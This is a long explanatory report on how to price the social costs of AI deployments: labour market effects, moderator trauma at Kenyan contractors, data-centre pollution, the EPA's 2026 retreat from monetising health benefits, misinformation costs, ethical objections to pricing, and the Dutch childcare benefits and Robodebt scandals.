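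Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. Some of the trends also began before generative AI was in wide use.

Other evidence is mixed:

- **France:** Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI*, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations. But fewer contracts were ending too, and firms that used AI heavily had no significant difference in total employment.
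- **Denmark:** Humlum and Vestergaard linked chatbot use to official records and found precisely estimated zero effects on earnings and hours, according to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026). Workplaces did reorganise tasks and create new AI-related roles.
- **American graduates:** Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in unemployment in summer 2026, even when they added people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed.
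- **American firms:** Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found slower junior hiring at firms that adopted AI. But *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also cites research linking GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, to more hiring of entry-level software engineers.

These findings can all be true. Call-centre hiring can fall without a rise in unemployment if the young people who would have taken those jobs find other work.

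### Attributing job losses to one deployment

This evidence is too weak to attribute any particular job loss to one deployment. Exposure measures describe what AI could do in an occupation and don't record how an employer used it. People at this office could also have lost jobs even if the average effect on employment nationwide was zero.

The analyst should instead use the office's own records, such as the business case for the assistant, which may include the number of posts managers expected to cut. The analyst can then estimate how many posts would have gone anyway from the cuts at similar offices without an assistant. Suppose the office cuts ten posts while comparable offices cut four, so the assistant accounts for about six. If the office dismissed two of those six people and left four posts vacant after retirements, the dismissals cost £186,200, at £93,100 each in a weak job market.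 Pricing all ten posts as dismissals would give £931,000.

The four vacant posts also have a cost, because four applicants did not get a job. Nobody knows who they are or what they did instead. They probably lost less than the dismissed workers, who had built up experience and seniority. The analyst should report the number of vacancies and separately test a lower price for them than for the dismissals.

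### Staff who keep their jobs

AI can make jobs better or worse, but payroll and tax records cannot show which, because they contain pay and hours but little about what the work is like. Some of the software developers in METR's second experiment refused to work without AI, which suggests that they preferred having it. In the call centre, an assistant that takes the easy questions may leave staff with one angry or frightened claimant after another.

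| Change | What to measure | Is there a usable proxy? |
|---|---|---|
| Longer hours | Rotas and log-in times | Yes, the hourly wage |
| Faster pace | Calls per hour, breaks and sick leave | Partly: the cost of extra sick days, which leaves out the strain |
| Closer monitoring | What the software records and who sees it | Partly: the extra pay staff would want to accept it |
| Less autonomy | Which decisions staff can still make | Partly: the extra pay staff would want to accept it |
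| Skills gained or lost | Performance without AI, and later pay | Partly: retraining costs, or pay differences between jobs |

An analyst can put a price on monitoring by asking staff to choose between imaginary jobs that differ in pay and in how closely software watches the worker. If 20 people who each earn £28,000 would want 3% more pay to accept constant monitoring, the harm is £16,800 a year. Comparing the pay of real jobs with and without monitoring is less reliable, because people with few alternatives may have to accept both close monitoring and low pay.

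Wellbeing valuation rarely works for a group this small. A fall of 0.1 points in life satisfaction across 20 people for a year would be worth £26,000, but a survey of 20 people is far too small to detect it. A change in job satisfaction is easier to detect, but the analyst can't price a point of it at £13,000, because that WELLBY value applies only to life satisfaction.

### Data labellers and content moderators

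Some of the worst documented harm to workers in the technology industry has happened at contractors that employ data labellers and content moderators. Moderators decide which posts a platform should remove. Sama, a contractor in Nairobi, did both labelling and moderation for Meta, the owner of Facebook.

*The human cost of keeping social media clean* (Odongo, 2026) reports, citing court records, that a psychiatrist diagnosed more than 140 former moderators in Kenya with conditions including severe post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), anxiety and depression. Of those evaluated, 81% had severe or extremely severe PTSD, and symptoms lasted at least a year after they left the job. They had watched videos of murders, suicides and child abuse, and had to judge each item within 70 seconds, later 50. The diagnoses are evidence in a lawsuit, so the people examined may not be typical of all moderators.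 An analyst can't apply the 81% to a whole workforce, let alone to people who label harmless text.

Labellers have made similar claims. Muthoni (2026) reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that 30 former Sama workers have sued over work that included labelling video, some of it from Meta's smart glasses, to train Meta's AI. One said everything on his screen on the first day was sexual. In the earlier moderators' case, Meta denied being their employer, and the companies said professionals looked after moderators' mental health.

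Even workers' pay is hard to establish. The court documents Odongo examined give a rate of about $2.20 an hour in Kenya, against $18 to $20 in other countries. Odongo also reports that workers claimed to earn roughly 21,000 shillings a month, which would cover 74 hours of work at the Kenyan rate. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre carries a report of 60,000 shillings, which would cover 212 hours. These figures may describe different jobs or years, so an analyst would need contracts and payslips to reconcile them.

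Compensation claims are no better as financial proxies. Muthoni reports that the 30 workers want 3.6 billion shillings, or about $930,000 each. Odongo attributes the same sum to almost 190 moderators, which would be about $147,000 each. Newsday reported in 2024 that some 185 moderators were seeking $1.6 billion, or more than $8 million each. But Nothias, in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*, gives 1.6 billion as the demand in a different case, about hateful posts.

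The moderators' case has not produced an award that could replace these figures. In April 2026 the court ordered officials linked to Meta and its contractors to testify (Capital Business, *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives*, 2026), but it did not rule on liability. Facebook settled with American moderators in 2020 (The Christian Science Monitor, *'They should care about us'*). A settlement also reflects each side's chances in court, so it does not measure the injury. In November 2026 the Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, called for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing (Ngugi, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*, 2026).

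Many of these workers have also lost their jobs. Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi when its Meta contract ended, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) reports that Telus, another contractor, gave the same reason for cutting 2,062 jobs in Barcelona, but that a union is suing and alleges retaliation against workers who exercised their rights. Neither the loss of a contract nor the alleged retaliation involves AI replacing the workers, so an analyst should not record these redundancies as automation without further evidence.

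### The same injury at different wages

Suppose two moderators, one in Kenya and one in the United States, develop the same illness and each miss 1,000 hours of work. An analyst who prices the illness by lost wages would record a harm of $2,200 in Kenya and $18,000 in the United States. A company that moved the work of 100 such moderators from the United States to Kenya would cut the recorded harm from $1.8 million to $220,000, although just as many people would be ill.

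The table compares some alternatives on the assumption that prices in Kenya are 40% of American prices and that the illness lowers life satisfaction by 1.5 points for two years, a loss of three WELLBYs.

| Method | Kenya | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Lost wages | $2,200 | $18,000 |
| Lost wages, adjusted for purchasing power | $5,500 | $18,000 |
| WELLBY priced from each worker's income | $6,700 | $55,100 |
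| WELLBY at £13,000 for everyone, with a pound worth $1.30 | $50,700 | $50,700 |
| One uniform value, here the American wage loss | $18,000 | $18,000 |

Adjusting for purchasing power accounts for cheaper goods in Kenya but leaves most of the gap. Using WELLBYs doesn't remove the gap either if the analyst prices them from local incomes. The third row divides yearly pay for 2,000 hours by 1.96, as in the Treasury's income method, so it reproduces the eightfold difference in wages. Distributional weights could offset that difference, but only if the analyst applies them across countries.

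A uniform value treats the two workers equally and is easy to apply, but someone has to choose it, and it does not reflect how badly each person suffers. Applying a single price per WELLBY assigns a higher value to greater harm, but it requires evidence of how far each worker's life satisfaction fell, which a diagnosis alone does not provide.

Workers' preference for cash over prevention is a weak reason for a company to record less harm when it caused the illness and never offered them the cash. An economist might argue that a worker in Kenya would rather have $10,000 in cash than have someone spend $50,000 on preventing the illness. That preference matters when a charity decides how to spend a fixed budget on the workers' behalf.

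The analyst should therefore price the loss of wellbeing at the same WELLBY price in every country, and enter lost earnings in a separate row at local wages, because that is the money the workers lost. Without evidence on life satisfaction, it is better to report how many people were injured and how severely. A British analyst who followed the Green Book would leave out the Kenyan workers, because the Green Book counts only value to UK residents. SROI has no such limit, so an SROI study would need another reason to leave them out.

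## Pricing pollution and other effects on third parties

Air pollution from generating electricity for data centres is AI's best-documented harm to third parties, the people who neither use a system nor work with it. Researchers have data or tested models for every step from a data centre's power demand to the resulting deaths. A price for this non-market effect therefore has more support than a price for a false accusation or a loss of privacy.

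### From electricity to a sum of money

Muller (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, estimated that about 2,800 US data centres caused $24.6 billion of damage in 2025 through the electricity they used. Air pollution accounts for $4.6 billion of this and greenhouse gases for $20 billion. The air pollution estimate takes five steps:

1. Estimate the electricity. Muller multiplied each centre's computing power by an overhead factor for cooling and similar needs, by the hours in a year, and by 55%, the assumed share of capacity in use. A centre with 10 megawatts of computing equipment and an overhead factor of 1.3 would use 10 × 1.3 × 8,760 × 0.55 = 62,634 megawatt-hours (MWh) a year.
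2. Estimate the emissions. Muller multiplied the electricity by the average emissions per MWh in the centre's grid region, counting nuclear, wind and solar plants in the average.
3. Estimate the exposure. An air-quality model, AP4, calculates how much the emissions raise the level of fine particles, or PM2.5, in each county.
4. Estimate the deaths, using research that followed people in more and less polluted places.
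5. Multiply the deaths by a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million, the same for all ages and incomes.

The fourth step uses this formula, in which β is the strength of the link between particles and deaths:

extra deaths = population × yearly death rate × (1 − e^(−β × rise in PM2.5))

*Health-Informed Computing* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a similar study, uses two values of β, 0.00639 and 0.01133. Suppose PM2.5 rises by 0.01 micrograms per cubic metre in a county of a million people, 1% of whom die each year. The lower value gives 0.64 extra deaths and the higher one 1.13, so at Muller's price the harm is $6.4 million or $11.3 million. A VSL is meant to price this kind of risk, where nobody could notice the change in the air or say whose death it caused.

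Some inputs are weaker than others. The 55% is an assumption within a range of 50% to 60%, because Muller had no meter readings. The figures for particles that power plants emit directly date from 2021. The estimate also leaves out illness, partly to avoid counting someone's asthma and later death as two separate harms.

### The price of carbon

Four fifths of Muller's total depends on the social cost of carbon, the present value of the future damage from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. Muller used about $190 a ton, a 2023 estimate from the Biden administration, and also tested the same administration's earlier estimate of about $50.

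| Assumption changed | Total damage in 2025 |
|---|---|
| None | $24.6 billion |
| Carbon costs $50 a ton | $9.9 billion |
| Particles have a stronger effect on deaths | $30.7 billion |
| Data centres use 75% of their capacity | $33.6 billion |

Muller's range of $10 billion to $33 billion comes from changing one assumption at a time. Changing the last two together would give about $42 billion.

Switching to the lower carbon price removes $14.7 billion from the total damage, more than three times the damage from air pollution. The amount of carbon dioxide is well known, but its price depends on long-term projections of damage and on how much weight the analyst gives to future generations. The good evidence on deaths from air pollution supports only the smaller part of the total. An analyst should enter the two kinds of damage in separate rows and show the carbon row at both prices. Both carbon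 prices already discount future damage, so the analyst should not discount it again.

### How well the estimates agree

*Data centers linked to hundreds of premature US deaths* (Edwards, 2026) reports that MIT researchers have also estimated the deaths. The death counts given below for Muller come from dividing the damage by the value of a statistical life (VSL).

| | Muller | Han and colleagues | MIT researchers |
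|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2025 | 2023 | 2023 |
| Deaths | About 460 | 433 (320 to 546) | 650 |
| Cost to health | $4.6 billion | $6.7 billion ($5.0 billion to $8.3 billion) | Not in Edwards's report |

Han and colleagues estimate a higher cost from slightly fewer deaths, partly because they also price illnesses such as asthma. They leave out climate damage, so their total is comparable only with Muller's $4.6 billion. The two estimates of deaths are fairly close, but both studies use the same kind of formula to link particles to deaths, so their agreement is not evidence that the formula is right.

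The most quoted figure from Han and colleagues, more than $20 billion a year by 2028, is the forecast for their high-growth scenario. Their low-growth scenario gives $11.7 billion. Both rely on emissions forecasts that reflect regulations as of May 2018.

Mytton's *Overestimating data center public health costs* criticised the first version of the study, especially its assumption that backup diesel generators emit 10% of what their permits allow. Mytton took this to mean about 36 days of continuous running a year, roughly 30 times normal use, but permits do not assume that generators run all year. The 2026 revision cites records showing that generators at Virginia's data centres emitted about 7% of the permitted amount in 2023, so 10% is only somewhat high. Leaving out the generators would cut the 2023 total by 8%. Mytton also objected to the original forecast of electricity demand, and the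 revision uses the government-funded range that Mytton considered credible.

Masley, a blogger, argues that the study makes a modest national problem look large. Outdoor air pollution kills about 83,000 Americans a year by Masley's figures, so 433 deaths would be about 0.5% of the total. Han and colleagues also describe the national burden as modest. The small share matters to a government deciding which source of pollution to tackle first, but it doesn't lower the price in a value map, because a death counts the same however many people die of other causes.

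The deaths often occur far from the data centres, because the power plants may be in another state and wind carries their pollution further. Edwards reports that Virginia and Texas had the largest demand, while Nebraska and Iowa had some of the highest death rates per million people. MIT Climate Portal's *Study reveals data centers’ long-distance damage to air quality* also places some of the highest impacts in the Midwest. An analyst who interviewed only people living near a data centre would therefore miss most of the people it harms.

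People living near a data centre can still suffer serious local effects that a regional average hides. Masley's main example is xAI's Colossus data centre in South Memphis, where the company ran dozens of gas turbines near homes in an already polluted area. A site like this needs its own study. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reports that one of its researchers has estimated the health costs of half a dozen AI data centres and fossil fuel power plants to inform communities and decision-makers.

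### One deployment's share

To estimate a deployment's share, the analyst multiplies its electricity use by the damage per MWh where the data centre is. Suppose the benefits office's assistant answers 500,000 questions a year and each uses 3 watt-hours, including cooling. That is 1.5 MWh. If training the model took 50,000 MWh and the office accounts for one in 100,000 of all its uses, its share of the training is another 0.5 MWh. These quantities are invented, but the damage per MWh comes from Muller's figures:

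| Data centre's location | Damage per MWh | Air pollution's part of it | Damage from the office's 2 MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon | $66 | $8 | $132 |
| Virginia | $92 | $19 | $184 |
| Iowa | $152 | $41 | $304 |

Even in Iowa, the damage is far less than the £1,500 price of one false accusation in the earlier example, so the analyst can leave it out of the ratio as immaterial and publish the estimate. If each question set off a long series of automated tasks and used 100 times as much electricity, the damage in Iowa would be about $23,000, and the analyst would have to include it in the ratio.

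Analysts can divide pollution damage among users by their electricity use because harm to health rises almost in proportion to emissions, so it makes little difference whose emissions they count first. But an SROI study needs the damage from the power plants that would have generated less without the deployment, which may differ from the average per MWh. Suppose half a region's electricity comes from nuclear plants that cause no pollution damage and half from gas plants that cause $160 of damage per MWh. The average is $80 per MWh, but if only the gas plants respond to extra demand, the deployment causes $160 of damage for each MWh it uses. This marginal figure is the one to use when deciding whether to add or remove a deployment, though the average is suitable for a national total. The analyst should also subtract the damage from whatever claimants would have used instead, such as a public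 chatbot.

If a supplier's fee already includes a carbon tax, the analyst should subtract the tax from the investment before entering the climate damage, to avoid counting the same harm twice.

For AI as a whole, Muller used an International Energy Agency estimate that AI accounts for roughly 15% of data centres' electricity. This gives 38 terawatt-hours and $3.7 billion of damage in 2025. Muller calls the calculation provisional, and AI's share has probably grown since. Still, the full $24.6 billion overstates AI's damage, since cryptocurrency mining alone causes a quarter of it.

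Muller concludes that the damage is small compared with AI's possible benefits, equal to 2.4% of the gain if AI raises national output by 0.5%. The $3.7 billion in damage is also about 3% of the $116.2 billion a year in consumer surplus that Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated for July 2025. However, neither percentage shows how the harm is distributed, and the people who breathe the pollution may not be the users who benefit.

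The prices are more reliable for comparing locations than for judging whether AI is worthwhile. Han and colleagues modelled what would happen if a technology company moved computing work among its 13 US sites to reduce harm to health. In the model, the health cost fell by 26%, from $393 million to $290 million, and the company's electricity bill fell by 2%. Moving work to minimise carbon emissions raised the health cost by 3%. Doubling the value of a statistical life would double every site's health cost and leave their ranking unchanged, so the company could choose the least harmful site without settling that value.

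### Electricity bills and water

Data centres can also raise their neighbours' electricity bills. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) reports that an Ohio utility told households to expect a $27 increase in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. The increase is already measured in money, but not all of it is necessarily a loss to society. The part that pays for new power lines uses up labour and materials, but any part that raises the profits of existing power plants is a transfer, which the analyst should list separately, as with redundancy pay.

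Water is harder to price because many places keep it cheap so that everyone can afford it. Using a gallon also does more harm where water is scarce, as Faivre and Cen point out, so one national price would be wrong almost everywhere. The utility's charge shows what the data centre pays but not the harm to other water users, and the analyst would need local evidence of shortages or low pressure to estimate that harm.

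### The EPA stops pricing health benefits

In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. It announced the change in a rule limiting new gas turbines' emissions of nitrogen oxides, which help to form both pollutants. The agency released its analysis on 12 January, according to Harvard EELP's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026). EDF, an American environmental campaign group, notes that the rule lets some temporary turbines, which data centres can use, emit more than others.

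The EPA mainly cited uncertainty, arguing that its earlier estimates had given the public "false precision and confidence". The agency will still estimate changes in emissions while it considers other techniques, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026).

Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, published a detailed rebuttal through Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington. Hubbell once led the EPA team that built its software for estimating these benefits, so he is partly defending his own work. They divide the EPA's case into five arguments:

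| EPA's argument | Hubbell and Krupnick's reply |
|---|---|
| Past analyses did not describe the uncertainty properly | The EPA published ranges and sensitivity analyses for decades, and expert panels reviewed its methods |
| Single figures mislead when the evidence is uncertain | Government guidance asks for a central estimate together with a range |
| The EPA lacks the confidence to price health effects, for instance with a VSL | Hundreds of studies support the VSL, and agencies under presidents of both parties have used it |
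| Benefits are too uncertain where air already meets the national standard | The standard is a policy choice, and the evidence shows no level below which particles are harmless |
| Rules aimed at other pollutants should not count these benefits | An analysis should count every important effect, intended or not |

The EPA is right that a single figure can mislead. Muller's $4.6 billion estimate of air pollution damage more than doubles with a different study of the link between particles and deaths. But the EPA could have corrected this by reporting a wider range instead of removing the figure. It also applied its standard only to benefits. Hubbell and Krupnick found that it gave six lines to uncertainty about costs and still reported the costs in dollars.

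### Does leaving out a value set it at zero?

Leaving an effect out of a total or a ratio is the same as valuing it at zero, and this can influence a decision, as the turbine rule shows. EPA (2026) estimates that the rule will save industry between $34 million and $87 million, discounted at 3%, but gives the change in nitrogen oxides only in tons. The total change from 2027 to 2032 ranges from a decrease of 765 tons to an increase of 220 tons, so even the direction of the effect on health is unclear.

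The savings come from looser limits on some large, efficient turbines. The EPA counts the fuel they save over 30 years but lists their emissions only to 2032. If their extra emissions continue for the same 30 years and are discounted at the same 3%, health damage of about $11,000 per ton would cancel the savings. This calculation ignores the climate benefit of burning less fuel. Anyone who approves the looser limits on the basis of the dollar figures is assuming that the health damage is below that level, which the EPA has not estimated in dollars.

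Robinson argues in *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution* that leaving out uncertain benefits falsely suggests they are zero. Her example is the national standard for fine particles, for which the EPA had estimated costs of about $590 million and benefits of more than $22 billion in 2032. Even if the EPA had overestimated the benefits by a factor of 37, they would still cover the costs. Counting the benefits as zero would change the decision, even though it would be the same whether they were $10 billion or $30 billion.

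The change may affect much larger rules too. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, which Hubbell co-wrote, estimates that repealing greenhouse gas limits for power plants loses health benefits worth more than double the EPA's estimated savings. If that estimate is right, the repeal looks beneficial only when the analysis leaves out health.

A decision-maker can weigh an effect that has no price only if its size is clear. A minister or manager can't tell from tons of nitrogen oxides how many people will die. As Robinson also points out, estimating deaths requires estimating how emissions change people's exposure and how that exposure affects their health. An analyst who distrusts the VSL can leave the deaths unpriced and report the expected number beside the ratio. Readers can then see the harm and make the moral judgement themselves.

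If the plausible range for a harm is entirely above zero, the analyst should calculate the ratio at both ends of the range. A price of zero would be more precise than the range but certainly wrong. If the analyst can't defend any upper limit, they should leave the row without a price.

### False information, fraud and time spent checking

Polluted information is much harder to price than polluted air. Faivre and Cen divide its costs into two kinds. People spend time and money checking AI output before they use it, and they have to correct decisions they based on false output. Producing the content costs very little, while the checking falls to users, platforms and public institutions. Faivre and Cen describe the harm as diffuse and hard to trace to particular outputs or platforms.

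An analyst can measure part of the cost that a single deployment imposes on third parties. If advisers at a welfare charity log 300 hours a year checking what the benefits office's AI assistant told claimants, the cost at £20 an hour is £6,000. The analyst should deduct the hours the advisers would otherwise have spent correcting mistakes by the office's human staff. The analyst should also count the money claimants lose by acting on wrong answers, which the office can estimate by following up a random sample of conversations.

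Both the quantity and the cause of an effect become uncertain for people who do not deal directly with the office. Suppose an analyst assumes, without evidence, that a system that writes articles produces between 1,000 and 10,000 false statements a year, that readers act on between 1% and 10% of them, and that each mistake costs between £1 and £10. The total cost is then between £10 and £10,000 a year. The highest figure is 1,000 times the lowest, whereas Muller's highest total for data centres is less than four times the lowest. Better price data would narrow only the range for the cost of each mistake.

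Fraud has the opposite problem, because the loss may be known exactly while AI's part in it is not. If criminals use a chatbot to write messages that cost victims £50,000, bank records show the loss but not how many victims would have fallen for messages the criminals wrote themselves or with another company's model. Faivre and Cen also list legal costs, insurance and stronger security among the costs of AI-assisted cyberattacks. A company that improves its security because of AI in general can't attribute that spending to a particular deployment.

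Loss of trust is even harder to divide among deployments. Each MWh adds a similar amount of pollution damage within a region, but trust has no comparable unit. One more false article may change nothing when people already doubt what they read, even though millions of earlier ones may have caused that doubt. Dividing the total harm by the number of articles would give each the same price, although earlier and later articles could have had very different effects.

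Governments can respond to harms without working out what each deployment caused. Faivre and Cen suggest that taxes on unusually high profits could raise money from the companies that gain most from large models, though such taxes would not discourage any particular harm. An SROI analyst cannot take this approach, because an SROI ratio describes one deployment. The analyst should price the time spent checking answers and the losses that can be linked to the deployment by evidence, then report the rate of false answers and the number of people who received them.

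## Harms that a price may misrepresent

Better data could narrow the price ranges for pollution and false information. For some other harms, critics argue that even perfect data would not help, because money is the wrong kind of measure. They claim that some values share no common scale, that pricing can damage what it measures, that larger gains to others do not justify violating a person's rights, and that a total does not show who loses. All four claims apply to the benefits office's 40 false accusations a year.

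### Values without a common scale

Adding up effects in pounds assumes that every effect can be placed on one scale. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that some pairs of options can't be, because neither is better and they aren't equally good. Suppose a woman can't decide whether to live near her parents or near her friends. If the two options were equally good, a small improvement to one, such as an extra £100 for moving near her parents, would settle the matter, so if she still can't decide, they weren't equally good.

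Elizabeth Anderson gave a different reason why a price may misrepresent a harm in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993). She argued that people value a tool by using it, a friend by being loyal and a stranger by showing respect, and that money suits only things people value for their use. On this view, a claimant's good name and saved time are not different amounts of the same thing.

The best reply is that a larger sum often settles such choices. The woman might ignore £100 but move for £100,000, which suggests that her values are imprecise but still comparable, and an analyst can represent an imprecise value with a range. The reply fails when people refuse every sum. Raz thought that refusing to trade some things for money, such as a friendship, is part of having them, since someone who would drop a friend for money was never fully a friend. If claimants say that no payment would make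 a false accusation acceptable, the analyst should report how many said so rather than simply delete their answers as protests.

### Prices that change what they measure

People value some things partly because nobody can buy them. Praise, for example, is worth little if the person praised has paid for it. Kelman, in *Cost-Benefit Analysis* (1981), argued that pricing such a thing leads people to keep questioning whether it is worth so much, and so to value it less. He compared the analyst's price to a thermometer that changes the temperature of the liquid it measures. *Your Money or Your Life*, a review in The New Republic, reports that Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling go further, arguing that lives are priceless and that treating deaths as costs obscures what is at stake.

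Michael Sandel's *What Money Can't Buy* (2012) discusses day-care centres in Israel that began to fine parents for collecting their children late. More parents then came late. They seem to have treated the fine as a fee for extra childcare.

But the day-care parents paid the fine, whereas nobody pays a financial proxy. Governments have used a value of a statistical life (VSL) for decades without giving anyone the right to kill for that sum. The objection becomes serious if managers start to treat the proxy as a fee, as the parents treated the fine. An office would be doing this if it budgeted £60,000 a year for false accusations and then stopped looking for their causes.

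### Rights and other people's gains

Kelman imagines a city where the police can't catch a gang of thieves, so they frame an innocent man. His punishment deters enough thefts to prevent more suffering than it causes. Judged only by total suffering, framing him is justified, but most people would object because he has a right not to be punished for something he did not do. Other people keep their property because he is punished, but their gains do nothing to make up for the wrong done to him.

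The number of people helped or harmed still matters when rights are at stake. One of the replies to Kelman in Regulation's *Defending Cost-Benefit Analysis* (1981) compares two clean-air rules. One saves a single asthmatic from having to leave town but puts 1,000 people out of work, while the other helps 1,000 asthmatics and puts one person out of work. The choices are clearly different morally. Kelman himself accepts that rights are not absolute and can conflict.

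A right to fair treatment is more workable than a right never to be wrongly suspected, which would rule out every fraud check, including those by careful human staff. Fair treatment means that before the office stops a payment, it must have evidence, explain it, and let a person review the case. The cost of meeting these requirements is finite and should be counted in the investment. If the office does not meet them, faster answers for other claimants cannot make up for that.

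### Who loses

Suppose the assistant saves each of 10,000 claimants time worth £10, but 40 of them also suffer a false accusation priced at £1,500. The net benefit is £40,000, an average of £4 per claimant, although 9,960 claimants gained £10 each and the other 40 lost £1,490 each. An assistant that gave every claimant £4 would have the same total.

A net gain helps the people who lose only if someone actually compensates them, though economists sometimes defend it on the grounds that the winners could do so and still be better off. Distributional weights, which count gains and losses more heavily for poorer people, are a better defence. They would change little here because the people who gain and the people who lose are all benefit claimants with similar incomes, so only separate rows for the two groups would show that one gains and the other loses.

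### The price implied by a decision

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar and prominent defender of cost-benefit analysis, replies to such objections that every decision sets a price anyway. Kelman gives the general form of the argument. If regulators adopt a rule that saves 100 lives at a cost of $1 billion, they have in effect valued each life at $10 million or more. If the office refuses to spend £20,000 on checks that would prevent all 40 false accusations, it has valued preventing each one at less than £500. In *Accounting for the Human Cost* (The New York Review of Books, 2022), Sunstein also defends the method as a corrective to lobbying, ideology and bias.

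Kelman answers that an implied price plays no part in the reasoning. A cost-benefit analyst sets the price first and decides by calculation, whereas managers who deliberate weigh reasons and may learn the implied price only when someone works it out afterwards. This is a fair description of how people decide, but the implied price is still useful. If the office pays £5,000 to prevent one late payment and refuses £500 to prevent one false accusation, its managers should have to explain why. The explanation may be a tight budget, so the implied price can test consistency but isn't evidence of what an accusation is worth.

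Nussbaum (2000) argues in *The Costs of Tragedy* that working out what to do (the "obvious question") leaves open whether any available option is free from serious wrongdoing (the "tragic question"). If thousands of claimants would otherwise wait months for money they need for food, using the assistant may be the best choice, but the 40 people it falsely accuses still have a grievance. A positive net benefit is an answer only to the obvious question. Asking the tragic question gives the office reason to apologise, put things right, and examine why it had so few staff that it faced such a choice. An office that calculates a ratio can still ask the tragic question, but nothing in the ratio prompts it to.

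### Two mass accusations

Public authorities in the Netherlands and Australia have falsely accused large numbers of people with the help of automated systems, though only the Dutch system used machine learning.

The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications for childcare benefit for risk of error or fraud. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that non-Dutch nationality raised the score. Officials checked high-scoring applications by hand, without being told why the scores were high. The authority also demanded that parents repay whole years of benefit over small mistakes, and it investigated some parents because of the childcare agency they used. The model therefore caused only part of the harm, and the number of victims is not enough to work out how large that part was.

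Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, spread a person's income from a longer period evenly across fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then earned nothing and claimed benefits in the second half. Averaging gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden income while on benefits. The scheme issued a debt to anyone who could not explain the discrepancy.

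The Dutch figures below come mainly from government answers to parliament, in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). The Australian figures come from the judge who approved the latest settlement, Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*.

| | Dutch childcare benefits | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| People | 43,753 recognised victims by the end of 2025 | About 433,000 people with unlawful debts |
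| Money demanded | Not in the government's answers | At least A$1.763 billion, of which the state collected about A$751 million |
| Compensation per person | €30,000 for about 60% of victims, and about €40,400 on average | A fixed A$1,750 or A$1,000, or an individual assessment |
| Total compensation | More than €1.7 billion by the end of 2025 | About A$112 million in 2021, and up to A$475 million more in 2026 |

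Robodebt shows the danger of leaving harms unpriced. Ministers expected a package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, with most of the savings coming from Robodebt. Such a figure is hard to argue against when nobody has put a price on the harms.

But a price alone might not have stopped the scheme. At A$1,750 for each of the 433,000 people, the harm comes to A$758 million, less than half the expected saving. An SROI analyst would have had to notice that money taken from people who did not owe it is a transfer, not a gain to society. The rights argument against the scheme needs no arithmetic, because the government had no legal power to demand the money. According to Beach, the government continued despite legal advice and repeated tribunal decisions against income averaging.

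### Why compensation is a poor proxy

These payments give very different prices for a false accusation, though an analyst might use either because governments actually made them. At A$2 to the pound and 85p to the euro, the Robodebt payment of A$1,750 is £875 and the Dutch minimum of €30,000 is £25,500. In the earlier example, the assistant's other effects were worth £100,000 a year after costs. Using the Australian price leaves a net benefit of £65,000 a year, while using the Dutch price gives a net loss of £920,000.

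Some of this gap may reflect real differences in what people suffered. The average Robodebt demand was about A$4,100, while many Dutch parents had to repay tens of thousands of euros. Australia separately refunded the money it had collected. But awards also depend heavily on factors that have little to do with the harm.

A new legal claim raised the Australian total. The Conversation describes the A$112 million in the first settlement as interest on the money collected. A public inquiry later released documents suggesting that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared. The documents supported a claim of misfeasance in public office, and the government agreed to pay up to A$475 million more. The new settlement also covers more people, but the harm to those already in the case had not grown in proportion to the compensation.

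**Budgets** limit what each person can get. The second settlement caps compensation for a psychiatric illness at A$50,000 and for most other distress at A$20,000. Beach found the caps reasonable because they "appropriately recognise that the compensation sum is finite". If individually assessed claims total more than the money left after the fixed payments, each of those claimants gets proportionally less. About A$440 million remains after payments to the company that funded the case and a few others. SBS, an Australian broadcaster, reports about 125,000 registered claimants, so the average payment would be about A$3,500 if the fund paid out in full. If all 433,000 people shared the money, the average would be about A$1,000.

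**Politics** affects both the size of an award and how governments describe it. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Australia's Attorney-General, Rowland, whose party opposes the Liberals, said the amount reflected harm done by the "heartless and disastrous policies of the former Liberal government". The Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax* explains that the government is changing several laws so that claimants can keep the full sum, which could otherwise have been worth less to them.

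The payments also come late. At a discount rate of 3.5%, a fixed payment of A$1,750 in 2027 for a debt notice sent in 2017 has a 2017 value of about A$1,240. People who want more have to prove their loss, and one claimant objected that those in severe hardship had been least able to seek medical help or keep evidence.

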